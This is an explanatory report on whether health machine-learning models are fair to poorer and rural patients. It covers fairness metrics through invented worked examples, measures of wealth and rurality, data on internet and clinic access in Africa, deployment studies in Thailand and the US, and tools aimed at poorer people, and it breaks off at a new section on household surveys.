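# Fairness of Machine Learning in Health for Poorer and Rural Patients

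## What would it mean for a health model to be fair to poorer and rural patients?

In machine learning, a program learns from past examples to predict an outcome or produce an answer for a new case. The resulting program is called a model. Health systems use models to read X-rays, estimate who will fall ill, answer medical questions, and decide who gets help or who pays what. A model can do any of these jobs well on average but badly for a particular group of people. Algorithmic fairness is the field of research that measures such differences and tries to reduce them.

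Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023), in *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, trace the field's best-known fairness measures to American anti-discrimination law, which led researchers to look first at attributes such as race and gender. Poverty and rural residence raise other problems. Clinic forms normally record age and sex but seldom record signs of poverty, such as what the patient's house is made of. A poor patient in a remote district may also never reach the clinic where the model runs, and then its accuracy for that patient hardly matters.

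### From a patient to a decision

Suppose a health ministry wants to find tuberculosis, a lung infection that often goes undiagnosed, among people who come to clinics with a cough. Developers collect the records of past patients (age, symptoms, perhaps a chest X-ray) and each patient's laboratory result. They train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions move closer to the laboratory results. They then test it on patients whose records they held back, because a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them.

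The model gives each new patient a score between 0 and 1, which the clinic can read as a risk. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the clinic acts, in this case by ordering a laboratory test. An example with ten invented patients shows how researchers judge the result.

| Patient | Home | Score | Has tuberculosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Town | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | Town | 0.80 | Yes |
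| C | Town | 0.70 | No |
| D | Village | 0.60 | Yes |
| E | Village | 0.40 | No |
| F | Village | 0.25 | Yes |
| G | Town | 0.15 | No |
| H | Town | 0.10 | No |
| I | Village | 0.05 | No |
| J | Village | 0.05 | No |

Four of the ten patients have the disease, so the base rate (how common the condition is in a group) is 40%. This is higher than a real clinic would see, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four sick patients, a sensitivity of 75%, and leaves five of the six healthy patients unflagged, a specificity of 83%. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 0.2, the model also flags E and F, which raises sensitivity to 100% and lowers specificity to 67%. Statistics alone can't determine how many unnecessary tests are worth doing to find one more patient, because that also depends on money and values.

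The AUC measures how well a model ranks people, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in 21 of them (D scores below C, and F scores below both C and E), so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875.

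Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. The ten scores add up to 4.0, and four people are ill. The top four scores average 0.75, and three of those four patients are ill; the bottom six average 0.17, and one of those six is ill. By this test the model is well calibrated. If every score were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the model would predict two cases when there are four, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag no one. Because AUC depends only on ranking, two groups can have equal AUCs but very unequal sensitivity at the same threshold.

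### Equal in what respect?

The model's overall figures look respectable, but they look worse when the ten patients are split by where they live. Each group has five people, two of them ill. At the 0.5 threshold, the model finds both sick townspeople but only one of the two sick villagers, so sensitivity is 100% in town and 50% in the village. Specificity is 67% in town and 100% in the village. The scores predict 2.65 cases in town and 1.35 in the village, but each has two. The model is therefore well calibrated overall but overstates risk in town and understates it in the village.

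Researchers have named different kinds of equality, and *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) defines several of them using the example of a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Y = 1 means a person is ill, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags them, and A is their group, 0 or 1.

- Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of each group: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1).
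- Equalized odds holds when sensitivity and specificity are both the same across groups: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that concerns sick people, so it requires equal sensitivity only.
- Equal calibration holds when a given score means the same risk in each group: among people with a score of 0.3, about 30% are ill, whichever group they belong to.

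The ten-patient model fails all four criteria, but the clinic can fix some of them without retraining it. If the clinic keeps the threshold at 0.5 for townspeople and lowers it to 0.2 for villagers, the model flags D, E and F in the village. It then flags three of the five people in each group, with 100% sensitivity and 67% specificity in both, so demographic parity and equalized odds hold. The scores are still as badly calibrated as before.

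That repair works so neatly because the disease is equally common in both groups. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 townspeople and 200 of 1,000 villagers are ill, and that a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. The model satisfies equalized odds. In town it flags 40 sick and 95 healthy people, so 30% of the flags are correct. In the village it flags 160 sick and 80 healthy people, so 67% are correct. The model fails demographic parity, since it flags 13.5% of townspeople and 24% of villagers. It also fails equal calibration, because a flag corresponds to a different risk of illness in each place. Xu and colleagues, citing a theorem by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others, report that the criteria cannot all hold at once except in highly restricted special cases.

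The choice of fairness measure depends on which mistakes do the most harm. When a model is meant to find untreated illness, the worst mistake is missing a patient, so equal sensitivity seems the natural goal. When its output sets a price or a ration, overestimates do as much harm as underestimates, so calibration matters more. Demographic parity, which requires flagging each group at the same rate, looks like a poor fit for most clinical uses. If tuberculosis is four times as common in villages as in town, equal flagging means either missing villagers who have it or testing townspeople needlessly. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which optimising for parity made a model worse for every group.

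Leaving wealth out of a model does not ensure that it is fair to poorer patients. Xu and colleagues call this approach fairness through unawareness and judge it ineffective because other variables carry the same information. In their example, a patient's postal code can stand in for race. Distance to the clinic, years of schooling and the length of a medical record could similarly stand in for poverty. Xu and colleagues also describe a stricter idea, individual fairness, under which similar patients should get similar predictions. It is rarely used in practice because it is hard to define a measure of which patients are similar.

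### Reach comes before accuracy

All of these criteria concern people the model has already scored. Asiedu and colleagues name unequal access to the tool as a second kind of unfairness, alongside inaccuracy. The two need different remedies, and their effects can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

A model helps a sick person only if it reaches them, it flags their illness, and treatment follows. In a hypothetical richer urban group of 1,000 sick people, the model reaches 60% and flags 85% of those (its sensitivity), and treatment follows for 90% of those flagged, so it helps 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 459 people. In a poorer rural group of the same size, the figures are 15%, 75% and 50%, so it helps 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 56 people.

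| Change for the poorer rural group | People helped, of 1,000 sick |
|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| Sensitivity rises to 0.85 | 64 |
| Treatment rises to 0.90 | 101 |
| Reach rises to 0.60 | 225 |
| Reach and treatment both rise | 405 |

The richer urban group gets about 8.2 times as much benefit. This is the product of the ratios for reach (4), sensitivity (1.13) and treatment (1.8). A researcher who checked the model only in the clinics that use it would find a ten-point gap in sensitivity. Closing that gap would achieve equal opportunity, but the urban group would still get seven times the benefit.

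These numbers are invented, and others could change the answer. If the model caught only 20% of sick villagers, accuracy would be the bigger problem. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but a tool may work worst for the people it has yet to reach, so that sensitivity falls as reach grows. It leaves out false alarms, which cost a poor family a day's wages and a bus fare. When a government scores every household to set insurance premiums, there is no access gap at the scoring stage, and errors cause most of the harm. For most other tools, real figures for phones and clinics suggest that the access gap is wide.

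### Who counts as poor, and who as rural

Checking a model for any of these gaps means sorting patients into richer and poorer, urban and rural, and that sorting is less reliable than it looks. Economists working in lower-income countries often prefer to measure living standards by consumption, meaning what a household spends plus the value of what it grows and eats, but health surveys rarely collect consumption data. In *Making the Demographic and Health Surveys Wealth Index Comparable*, Rutstein and Staveteig (2014) attribute the omission to seasonal swings in income and spending, misreporting, and limited interview time.

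Surveys count possessions instead. The best-known version is the *Wealth Index* from the DHS Program, which runs the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), nationally representative household surveys in lower-income countries. Interviewers ask whether a household owns things such as a television or a bicycle, what its floor is made of, where its water comes from and what kind of toilet it has. A statistical procedure, principal components analysis, then gives each item a weight. Roughly, it finds the single combination of items along which households differ most, and gives large weights to items that tend to go together with other signs of wealth. Analysts add up each household's weighted items, rank people by their household's total, and divide the population into five equal groups, the wealth quintiles.

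Rutstein's first wealth index, from 1997, used weights that he had set by hand, and a refrigerator counted for as much as an electricity connection. Later versions were suspected of urban bias because a farmer's wealth may be in land and cattle, which early questionnaires did not ask about. Analysts now compute a common index from items that indicate much the same level of wealth everywhere. They then compute separate rural and urban indexes with extra items, such as farm animals and land for rural households and a toilet connected to a sewer for urban ones, and use the common index to put the two on one scale.

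The wealth index is relative, and reweighting cannot change that. Each survey's scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a score of 0.5 in one country has no fixed relation to a score of 0.5 in another, or in the same country ten years later. Rutstein and Staveteig point out that a household in the top fifth of an extremely poor country is not necessarily well-off. Likewise, a model that does equally well for "the poorest fifth" in two countries may be serving groups with quite different levels of wealth. To make scores comparable, Rutstein and Staveteig built an experimental index for 172 surveys, using Vietnam's 2002 survey as the baseline. When they used it to compare countries on child deaths, births, maternal care and nutrition, the absolute level of wealth usually mattered more than a household's rank within its own country.

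Poorer people are not always sicker. In a Tanzanian survey cited by the DHS Program, 11.4% of women in the wealthiest households had HIV, compared with 2.8% in the poorest. Base rates can differ by wealth in either direction, and these differences cause the conflict between fairness criteria.

Studies from richer countries use other stand-ins for poverty. In the United States, researchers often use insurance type, because Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, covers many poorer patients. Others use housing-based scores built from property records, such as a home's size and estimated value. Governments that give out benefits may use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as its roof and toilet. These measures overlap, but a household that is poor on one may not be poor on another, so a gap between insurance types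 might be smaller or larger if researchers had measured consumption instead.

"Rural" is defined even more loosely. Ruilin Ren, a sampling expert at the DHS Program, explained in a 2013 thread on the program's user forum, *Rural vs Urban definition*, that its surveys use each country's own definition. Some countries go by population size and others by infrastructure. According to UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), 58% of the world's population is urban by national definitions, but 81% live in cities or towns when every country is classified by the same method, based on population size and density. The difference is nearly 1.9 billion people.

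Many of them are in Africa and South Asia. UN DESA finds that definitions of "urban" vary most from country to country in sub-Saharan Africa, and that official statistics in South Africa, Nigeria and Ghana exclude more than half of the people in towns and semi-dense areas from the urban population. A "rural" sample from Ghana may therefore mix remote farmers with residents of sizeable towns, perhaps a short ride from a hospital. That would tend to make a model's rural gap look smaller than the gap remote farmers face.

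### Which differences matter in Africa

Wealth and residence are two of many characteristics by which a health model might treat people unequally. In a 2023 paper, Asiedu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a set of these characteristics for Africa, which they called "axes of disparities", and they extended it in 2024. Four axes describe countries: colonial history, national income level, country of origin or residence, and official language. Twelve describe individuals: race, ethnicity, ethnic language, religion, skin tone, gender, sexual orientation, age, disability, literacy and education, rural or urban location, and socio-economic status.

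The list puts the American priorities in a different order. The researchers argue that race as US law understands it does not transfer directly, because most Africans identify by nationality and ethnicity, and that socio-economic status underlies most of the other axes. Rural people are the most exposed to bad practice, since they tend to have less money, less schooling and fewer clinics. The 2024 paper also lists socio-economic status and rural or urban location among the attributes that organisations have collected in the past, so developers can often test for these two gaps with existing data, even if few do.

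The framework is based on a literature review and argument, and its authors then asked people whether they agreed with it. In *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (October 2024), Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues surveyed experts in machine learning, health and policy. For each axis, between 52% and 90% of the experts thought it was very or extremely likely to make AI tools perform differently for Africans. The percentages were highest for literacy and education, national income, language, rural or urban location, and race. The team also surveyed 672 members of the public in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda, most of whom expected a tool to work as well for them as for anyone else. Depending on the axis, 18% to 36% expected a difference, for better or worse.

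The number of experts differs between versions of the paper. The March 2024 preprint by Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2024) gives 28 in its abstract, and the published version gives 30. Both versions describe 57 experts who filled in the survey, 28 of whom were also interviewed, but a table in the published version lists 50. Answers to the interview question on whether colonial history affects AI add up to 28 (16 yes, 10 no, 2 maybe), so 57 surveyed and 28 interviewed are probably the right figures.

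The 50 experts seem to belong to a sister study, *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), whose experts have an identical breakdown by sex, age and country. The researchers interviewed 50 experts across 17 countries for up to two hours each. Many spoke of mistrust. They thought poorer areas could gain a great deal from AI in health care, but worried about whether the models would be equitable there. The study's public survey is evidently the same one of 672 people, since the month and the number of respondents per country match, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence on public opinion. Roughly three in four respondents said they would be likely to trust a health intervention that used AI. Asked about a tool that had proved less accurate for some group of people, 33% would use it anyway, 35% said it would depend and 31% would refuse.

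The survey ran online in English and admitted only people with at least a high-school diploma who read complex English very well and already knew something about AI, so this difference may not mean that experts worry more than the public does. More than half of the respondents had a bachelor's degree. They may be right that a tool would work well for them, and 32% said their own literacy would make it work better. *Nteasee* acknowledges that the sample largely leaves out the poor and rural patients whom the framework is most concerned with. The experts' views are also expectations rather than measurements, and *Nteasee* leaves it to future research to test the axes against how health tools perform in use.

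## Who gets access to health AI, and who is left out?

A health app helps only people who can open it. Everyone who answered the *Nteasee* survey online already used the internet, but most people in rural Africa do not. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates in *Facts and Figures* that 76% of the world's population uses the internet. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and it is 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas.

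In Africa, 55% of urban residents and 21% of rural residents were online, according to ITU's 2025 figures as reported in The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. Across low-income countries, only 14% of rural people were online, according to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025). The global rural figure rose from 58% in ITU's 2025 edition to 63% in its 2026 edition, but some of that rise may be due to revision, since ITU revises its past estimates with every edition.

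### Coverage without use

Lack of coverage explains little of Africa's low mobile internet use. *Africa's Mobile Internet Use Trails Coverage by 64%, GSMA Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports figures from GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators. At the end of 2025, mobile broadband reached 92% of Africans, but only 28% used mobile internet on their own device. *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* (TelecomLead) reports GSMA's figures for earlier years. The share of Africans without coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the share who had coverage but did not use mobile internet rose by nearly 20 points, to 64%. By subtraction, coverage grew by about 32 points over those nine years, but use grew by only about 12.

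GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa* (2026) concludes that the main task has shifted from building networks to getting people online. GSMA is a trade body whose members would have to pay for the missing masts, so it has a reason to stress getting people online, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion here.

Estimates of how many Africans are online run from 28% to more than half, mostly because they count different people. GSMA's 28% covers people of all ages who go online on their own device. ITU's 36% includes those who borrow one. Afrobarometer, a pan-African survey network, interviews only adults, and 46% of them said they never use the internet. Including children lowers GSMA's figure a great deal. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) reports that 25% of the whole population of sub-Saharan Africa used mobile internet on their own device in 2024, compared with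 42% of adults. The adult figure seems more relevant for a tool that a mother would use on behalf of a sick child.

Among adults, rural people in sub-Saharan Africa were 48% less likely than urban people to use mobile internet in 2024, down from 55% the year before. The rural-urban gap across all low- and middle-income countries was 25%. These figures probably understate the gap, because GSMA left very remote areas out of its consumer surveys and African definitions of "rural" are loose.

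Access differs about as much by poverty as by where people live. *Africa's digital divide is closing* (van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke, 2025) analysed Afrobarometer interviews with 53,444 adults in 39 countries, held between late 2021 and mid-2023. It measured "lived poverty" by how often a family had gone without food, water, medical care, cooking fuel or a cash income in the past year.

| Group | Owns a smartphone | Owns a computer |
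|---|---|---|
| No lived poverty | 72% | 43% |
| Low lived poverty | 55% | 22% |
| Moderate lived poverty | 44% | 13% |
| High lived poverty | 34% | 9% |
| Urban | 64% | 28% |
| Rural | 32% | 8% |
| Post-secondary education | 85% | 55% |
| No formal education | 17% | 3% |

Ownership varies more by schooling than by poverty or rural residence. These groups overlap, and the table can't separate the effects of being poor, living in a village and leaving school early. Ownership has grown since the interviews, but some countries are still far below the average. Afrobarometer's *Leave no Malawian offline*, which draws on its 2024/2025 survey round, reports that only 25% of adults in Malawi own a smartphone and 71% never use the internet.

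In sub-Saharan Africa, rural women have the least access to mobile internet. They are 34% less likely than rural men to use it, while women in the region's cities are 21% less likely than men there, according to GSMA figures reported by ITWeb, a South African technology news site.

### What a phone costs

GSMA identifies the price of a handset as the biggest barrier in the low- and middle-income countries it surveys, ahead of digital skills. GSMA (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, an entry-level internet-enabled device cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44% of their average monthly income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa.

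The AI boom is pushing up the price of phones because data centres and phone makers compete for memory chips. The price of these chips more than doubled from the summer of 2025 to early 2026, then rose by another 80–90% in a single quarter, reaching at least 3.6 times its starting level. Phones under $100 have been affected most, and GSMA expects the effects to be worst in emerging markets.

Mobile data is also less affordable than it seems. Worldwide, ITU's median price for a basic mobile data package is 1.2% of average national income per person, but in the least developed countries it is 6.1%, three times the usual affordability target of 2%. A person there who lives on a third of the average would pay about 18% of their income. People in low-income countries accordingly use little data, 3.4 gigabytes a month per subscription compared with 20 in high-income countries. In sub-Saharan Africa,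 60% of people with mobile internet get it through a feature phone or a 3G smartphone, so a health app that sends large images or video would exclude many people who are counted as connected.

There is some evidence from South Africa that price is what holds people back. The government removed a 9% duty on smartphones below R2,500 in April 2025, and GSMA found that monthly sales of entry-level phones rose from about 250,000 in March 2025 to about 460,000 in February 2026, according to EconoTimes. Nobody compared this rise with sales in a country that kept its duty, and the sales figures don't show how many buyers were new to the internet.

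### Who uses AI

Even among people who are online, AI use is much lower in poorer countries. In the World Bank study *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Yan Liu, Jingyun Huang and He Wang (2025) estimated from web traffic that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries.

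Multiplying these by ITU's shares of people online gives a rough figure for whole populations of about 22% in high-income countries and 0.2% in low-income ones, a hundredfold difference. Internet access accounts for a factor of about 3, and the remaining factor of about 34 arises among people who are already online. The estimate combines data from two different years, and web traffic misses people who talk to an assistant inside a messaging app, which is probably common in poorer countries. Still, correcting for these problems seems unlikely to close a gap this large.

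*Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft AI Economy Institute, 2026) counted all generative AI tools and found a much smaller gap between broader groups of countries. It estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" and 14.1% in the "Global South" used such tools in the second half of 2025. Six months earlier the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%, so the gap grew slightly.

### What a clinic needs

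A patient without a smartphone may still benefit from AI if the local clinic has it. But a rural health centre that wants to use software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis needs an X-ray machine, someone who can operate it, a computer, electricity, and either an internet connection or software that works offline. It also needs a laboratory or hospital to confirm the diagnosis and treat the patient. If any of these is missing, the software will not help the clinic's patients.

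Electricity is the best documented of the five. In *Energizing Health* (2023), the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank and two energy bodies found that more than one in ten health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity and about half lack a reliable supply. Rural facilities are less likely to have electricity than urban ones, and small clinics less likely than hospitals. Van Wyk-Khosa and colleagues found that only 22% of African households have grid power that works all the time, which matters to anyone who has to keep a phone charged.

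Health centres and clinics also tend to be less well equipped than hospitals. In *Service readiness of health facilities* (2017), Hannah Leslie, Donna Spiegelman and colleagues used surveys of 8,443 facilities in ten countries, seven of them African. They scored each facility on a WHO list of basic items such as power, water, simple tests and essential medicines. The 636 hospitals had 77% of the items on average, and the 7,807 health centres and clinics had 52%. Diagnostic equipment was among the most common gaps. Hospitals and clinics in the same country differed more than the countries did from one another, so a national average is a poor guide to what a village clinic could run. The surveys are now about a decade old.

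Models that predict risk from a patient's history need digital records of individual patients. Most African health ministries collect digital data from clinics, often through a system called DHIS2. But clinics mainly use it to report monthly totals, such as the number of malaria cases or births, rather than records of individual patients.

Staff are scarce too. Adam Ahmat, Sunny Okoroafor and colleagues (2022), in *The health workforce status in the WHO African Region*, counted 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that WHO treats as the minimum for delivering essential care. This shortage is the usual argument for AI in African clinics, since software might do part of a missing specialist's work, but clinics still need staff to take the images and act on the results.

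Patients also need somewhere to go for treatment after an AI tool detects a problem. In *Access to emergency hospital care provided by the public sector in sub-Saharan Africa in 2015*, Paul Ouma, Joseph Maina and colleagues (2018) mapped 4,908 public hospitals. They estimated that 29% of the region's people, about 287 million, lived more than two hours' travel from the nearest one. Even when the tool's positive result is correct, these patients face a long and expensive trip to the hospital.

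These shortages tend to occur in the same places. A clinic without steady power is also likely to be short of nurses and far from a hospital, so fixing one problem often isn't enough.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

A tool can run into trouble even where most of the requirements are met. Thailand has roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness unless doctors catch the damage early. When Google began testing a model there, the country had about 1,500 eye doctors, including only 200 retina specialists. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's model was expected to give a result in about ten minutes, and in laboratory tests it had graded such photographs about as well as specialists.

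For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede, Elizabeth Baylor and colleagues, most of them at Google, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in two provinces as the system came into use. A nurse was supposed to photograph the patient's eye, upload the picture for the model to grade on a distant server, and then tell the patient whether to see a specialist.

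The developers had set the system to reject blurred or dark photographs because a wrong grade could lead to a patient losing their sight. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). A good image needs a wide pupil, which requires a dark room, and only two of the eleven clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking rejected images in which they were sure they could see a healthy retina.

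Poor internet connections also delayed screening. Some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload while patients queued. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours on a screening day, and staff screened 100 people instead of the 200 they had expected.

The study required patients whose images the system could not grade to see a specialist, often at a hospital that took time and money to reach. Some nurses thought this was an unfair burden on people who probably had nothing wrong with their eyes, and discouraged patients from joining the study. The team later changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

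Beede and colleagues did not group patients by income, so their study is evidence of how health AI can fail to reach patients, but not of which patients lose most. However, slow uploads and long trips are a greater burden on patients who lose a day's pay. The Thai clinics also had cameras, power and trained nurses, which many African health centres lack.

The system later improved. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used it with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites, and it was about as accurate as the specialists who checked it. By October 2024 Google reported 600,000 screenings worldwide, and its partners in India and Thailand had pledged six million more over ten years, free to patients. That would meet only a small part of the need, because screening each of Thailand's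 4.5 million people with diabetes once a year would take 45 million screenings over the same period.

### Who adopts medical AI in the United States

Poor infrastructure can't fully explain uneven adoption of health AI, because adoption is also uneven in the United States, which has most of the infrastructure. One way to measure adoption there is through insurance claims, since doctors bill insurers with a code for each procedure and some codes exist only for AI tools. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for these codes.

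Regulators had approved more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims. Claims were much more likely to come from higher-income postal areas, metropolitan areas and places with an academic medical centre.

Most hospital AI is software that hospitals don't charge for separately, so it doesn't appear in billing codes, and researchers use surveys to measure its use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models, most often to predict how an inpatient's illness would develop. Of the hospitals using these models, 79% used ones from the company that supplied their electronic records.

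The US government's health technology office (2025) reports in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Around four in five urban hospitals used it, compared with a little over half of rural ones. The gap was even wider between hospitals that belonged to a larger system (86%) and independent ones (37%).

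A rural hospital that has a model may also know less about how well it works. Nong and colleagues found that only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with healthy profit margins and those in larger systems did more local testing. So a small hospital is more likely to use a model as the vendor supplied it, without testing it on its own patients, who may differ from those in the vendor's data.

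### Why the better-off tend to come first

Julian Tudor Hart, a family doctor in a Welsh mining village, described this pattern long before medical AI. In his 1971 article *The Inverse Care Law*, he wrote that the "availability of good medical care tends to vary inversely with the need for it". He added that this law operates most strongly where market forces govern medicine. Doctors who can choose will settle where patients are healthier, richer and easier to treat.

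In the United States, AI claims are concentrated in wealthier, urban places, and hospitals buy tools as their budgets allow. England's health service is publicly funded, and NHS England reported in 2025 that every stroke centre there had software that reads brain scans. But stroke is only one use of AI, and England is small and densely populated, so comparing the two countries can't isolate the effect of the market.

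*Explaining trends in inequities* (Victora, Vaughan and colleagues, 2000), a study of child health in Brazil, extended the inverse care law to predict how inequality changes over time. It proposed the inverse equity hypothesis: a new health measure reaches richer people first, so inequality grows, and it shrinks only once the rich have little left to gain and the poor catch up. In an invented example that illustrates this, poorer people follow the same path as richer ones, one stage behind.

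| Stage | Richer group using the tool | Poorer group using the tool | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 5% | 15 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 30 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 30 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 1.2 |

The gap in points widens and then narrows, while the ratio falls throughout. Two researchers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether inequality was rising from stage 1 to stage 3, depending on which measure they used.

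*The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) later tested the idea on births in health facilities, using 286 national surveys from 89 countries. The richest fifth was far ahead of everyone else where few women gave birth in a facility, while the poorest fifth trailed everyone else where most women did. So when a tool is just starting to spread, a programme aimed only at the very poorest would miss most of the people who lack it.

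Internet use follows the predicted pattern fairly well. In ITU's 2025 figures, 14% of rural people and about 40% of urban people in low-income countries used the internet, a gap of 26 points and a ratio of nearly 3. In Africa, where adoption is somewhat further along, the gap was 34 points and the ratio 2.6. Worldwide, the gap was 27 points and the ratio 1.5, and in high-income countries the ratio was only 1.1. These figures compare places at one moment, which is weaker evidence than following one place over time, and the first two groups overlap because most low-income countries are in Africa. But the trend over time also fits the pattern, as GSMA found that the rural shortfall in mobile internet use across low- and middle-income countries fell from 32% in 2021 to 25% in 2024.

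AI is at stage 1 on this scale, judging by the ChatGPT figures. Poorer countries may reach the later stages in time, as they did with mobile phones, but each new technology starts the sequence again. 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, according to ITU. If health tools keep moving to newer phones and faster networks, poorer patients could keep catching up on the last tool without ever having equal access to the current one. The hypothesis also does not guarantee that the poorer group will reach stage 5.

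### Tools that go to poorer places first

Poorer and rural patients are less likely to be left out when someone else pays for the tool and it can be brought to them. Tuberculosis screening is the clearest example, because the disease is concentrated among poor people, and governments and donors pay to find cases. In 2021, WHO recommended software as a substitute for human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over. Several of these programs run offline on a computer beside a portable X-ray machine.

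In Lima, Peru, mobile X-ray units with such software visited three districts. Courtney Yuen, Daniela Puma and colleagues (2021) evaluated the programme in *Identifying barriers and facilitators to implementation of community-based tuberculosis active case finding with mobile X-ray units in Lima, Peru* and counted 63,899 visitors in its first year. Staff tested people with abnormal scans at the van and accompanied those with tuberculosis to a health centre to begin treatment, so the programme dealt with the referral step that had gone wrong in Thailand. Lima is a city, though, and a van there can reach far more people in the same time than it could in a rural area.

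India has tried the same idea on a far larger scale. Its health ministry began a 100-day campaign in December 2024, at first in 347 high-priority districts, and reported screening nearly 130 million people from vulnerable groups. Some teams carried portable X-ray machines with AI software, but many of those people will have had only a set of questions about symptoms. The headline figure therefore shows how far the campaign travelled and leaves open how many people the AI reached. (Whether the software reads poorer patients' scans as accurately is a separate matter.)

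Even in the United States, an AI tool can be especially helpful to people whom ordinary care misses. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (Jane Huang, Roomasa Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared primary-care clinics at Johns Hopkins Medicine, some of which had begun to examine patients' eyes with AI during a normal visit. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients with diabetes who had their yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the other clinics. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the AI clinics and fell slightly elsewhere. The clinics were not chosen at random, so something else about them may have helped. The AI probably raised testing because patients no longer needed a second appointment with an eye doctor for the test.

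Phones can do something similar if the service needs only voice calls or text messages. Van Wyk-Khosa and colleagues found that 82% of African adults own a mobile phone, but 35% own only a basic one that can't go online. A service that uses calls or texts could therefore reach nearly twice as many people as an app. Voice calls also work for people who can't read, and the caller can speak the local language.

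In India, the non-profit ARMMAN runs mMitra, a programme that sends free automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of them poor. Many women stop listening after a while, and staff can phone only a few each week to draw them back. Aditya Mate, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, used machine learning to choose whom to phone. Their model uses each woman's past listening and registration details to estimate how likely she is to keep listening with and without a call. It then ranks women by how much difference a call would make rather than by how likely they are to drop out, since some would drop out even if called.

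In a seven-week trial, the researchers divided 23,003 women into three groups. One group received calls chosen by the model, another received calls in a fixed rotation, and the third received no extra calls. The model's choices cut the loss of listeners by about 30% compared with the other approaches. The trial measured listening and did not establish that the women or their babies were healthier.

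Kenya's PROMPTS service, run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health, answers pregnant women's questions by text message and uses AI to pick out the urgent ones for staff. It works on any phone, and Jacaranda has reported more than two million enrolments. Viamo, a company that runs free recorded-information lines with mobile operators, lets callers on basic phones speak a question and hear an AI-generated reply. Trials of whether such answers improve care are much scarcer than enrolment counts.

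Even services that work on the simplest phones leave people out. ITU estimates that only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Afrobarometer's higher figure covers only adults and includes many middle-income countries. Some people without a phone can borrow one. In Afrobarometer's surveys, another 10% of adults don't own a phone but live with someone who does, and just 7% live in a household without one. But a woman who hears her messages on her husband's phone may have to ask him before she can listen, and she may not want him to hear a message about HIV or contraception.

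## Do models built on household surveys predict worse for the poorest?

Household surveys include many people who are missing from phone and clinic data. DHS interviewers visit randomly chosen homes, including in remote villages, and often weigh and measure the children and test their blood. UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS) work similarly. Every record includes the household's wealth score and whether it is rural or urban.

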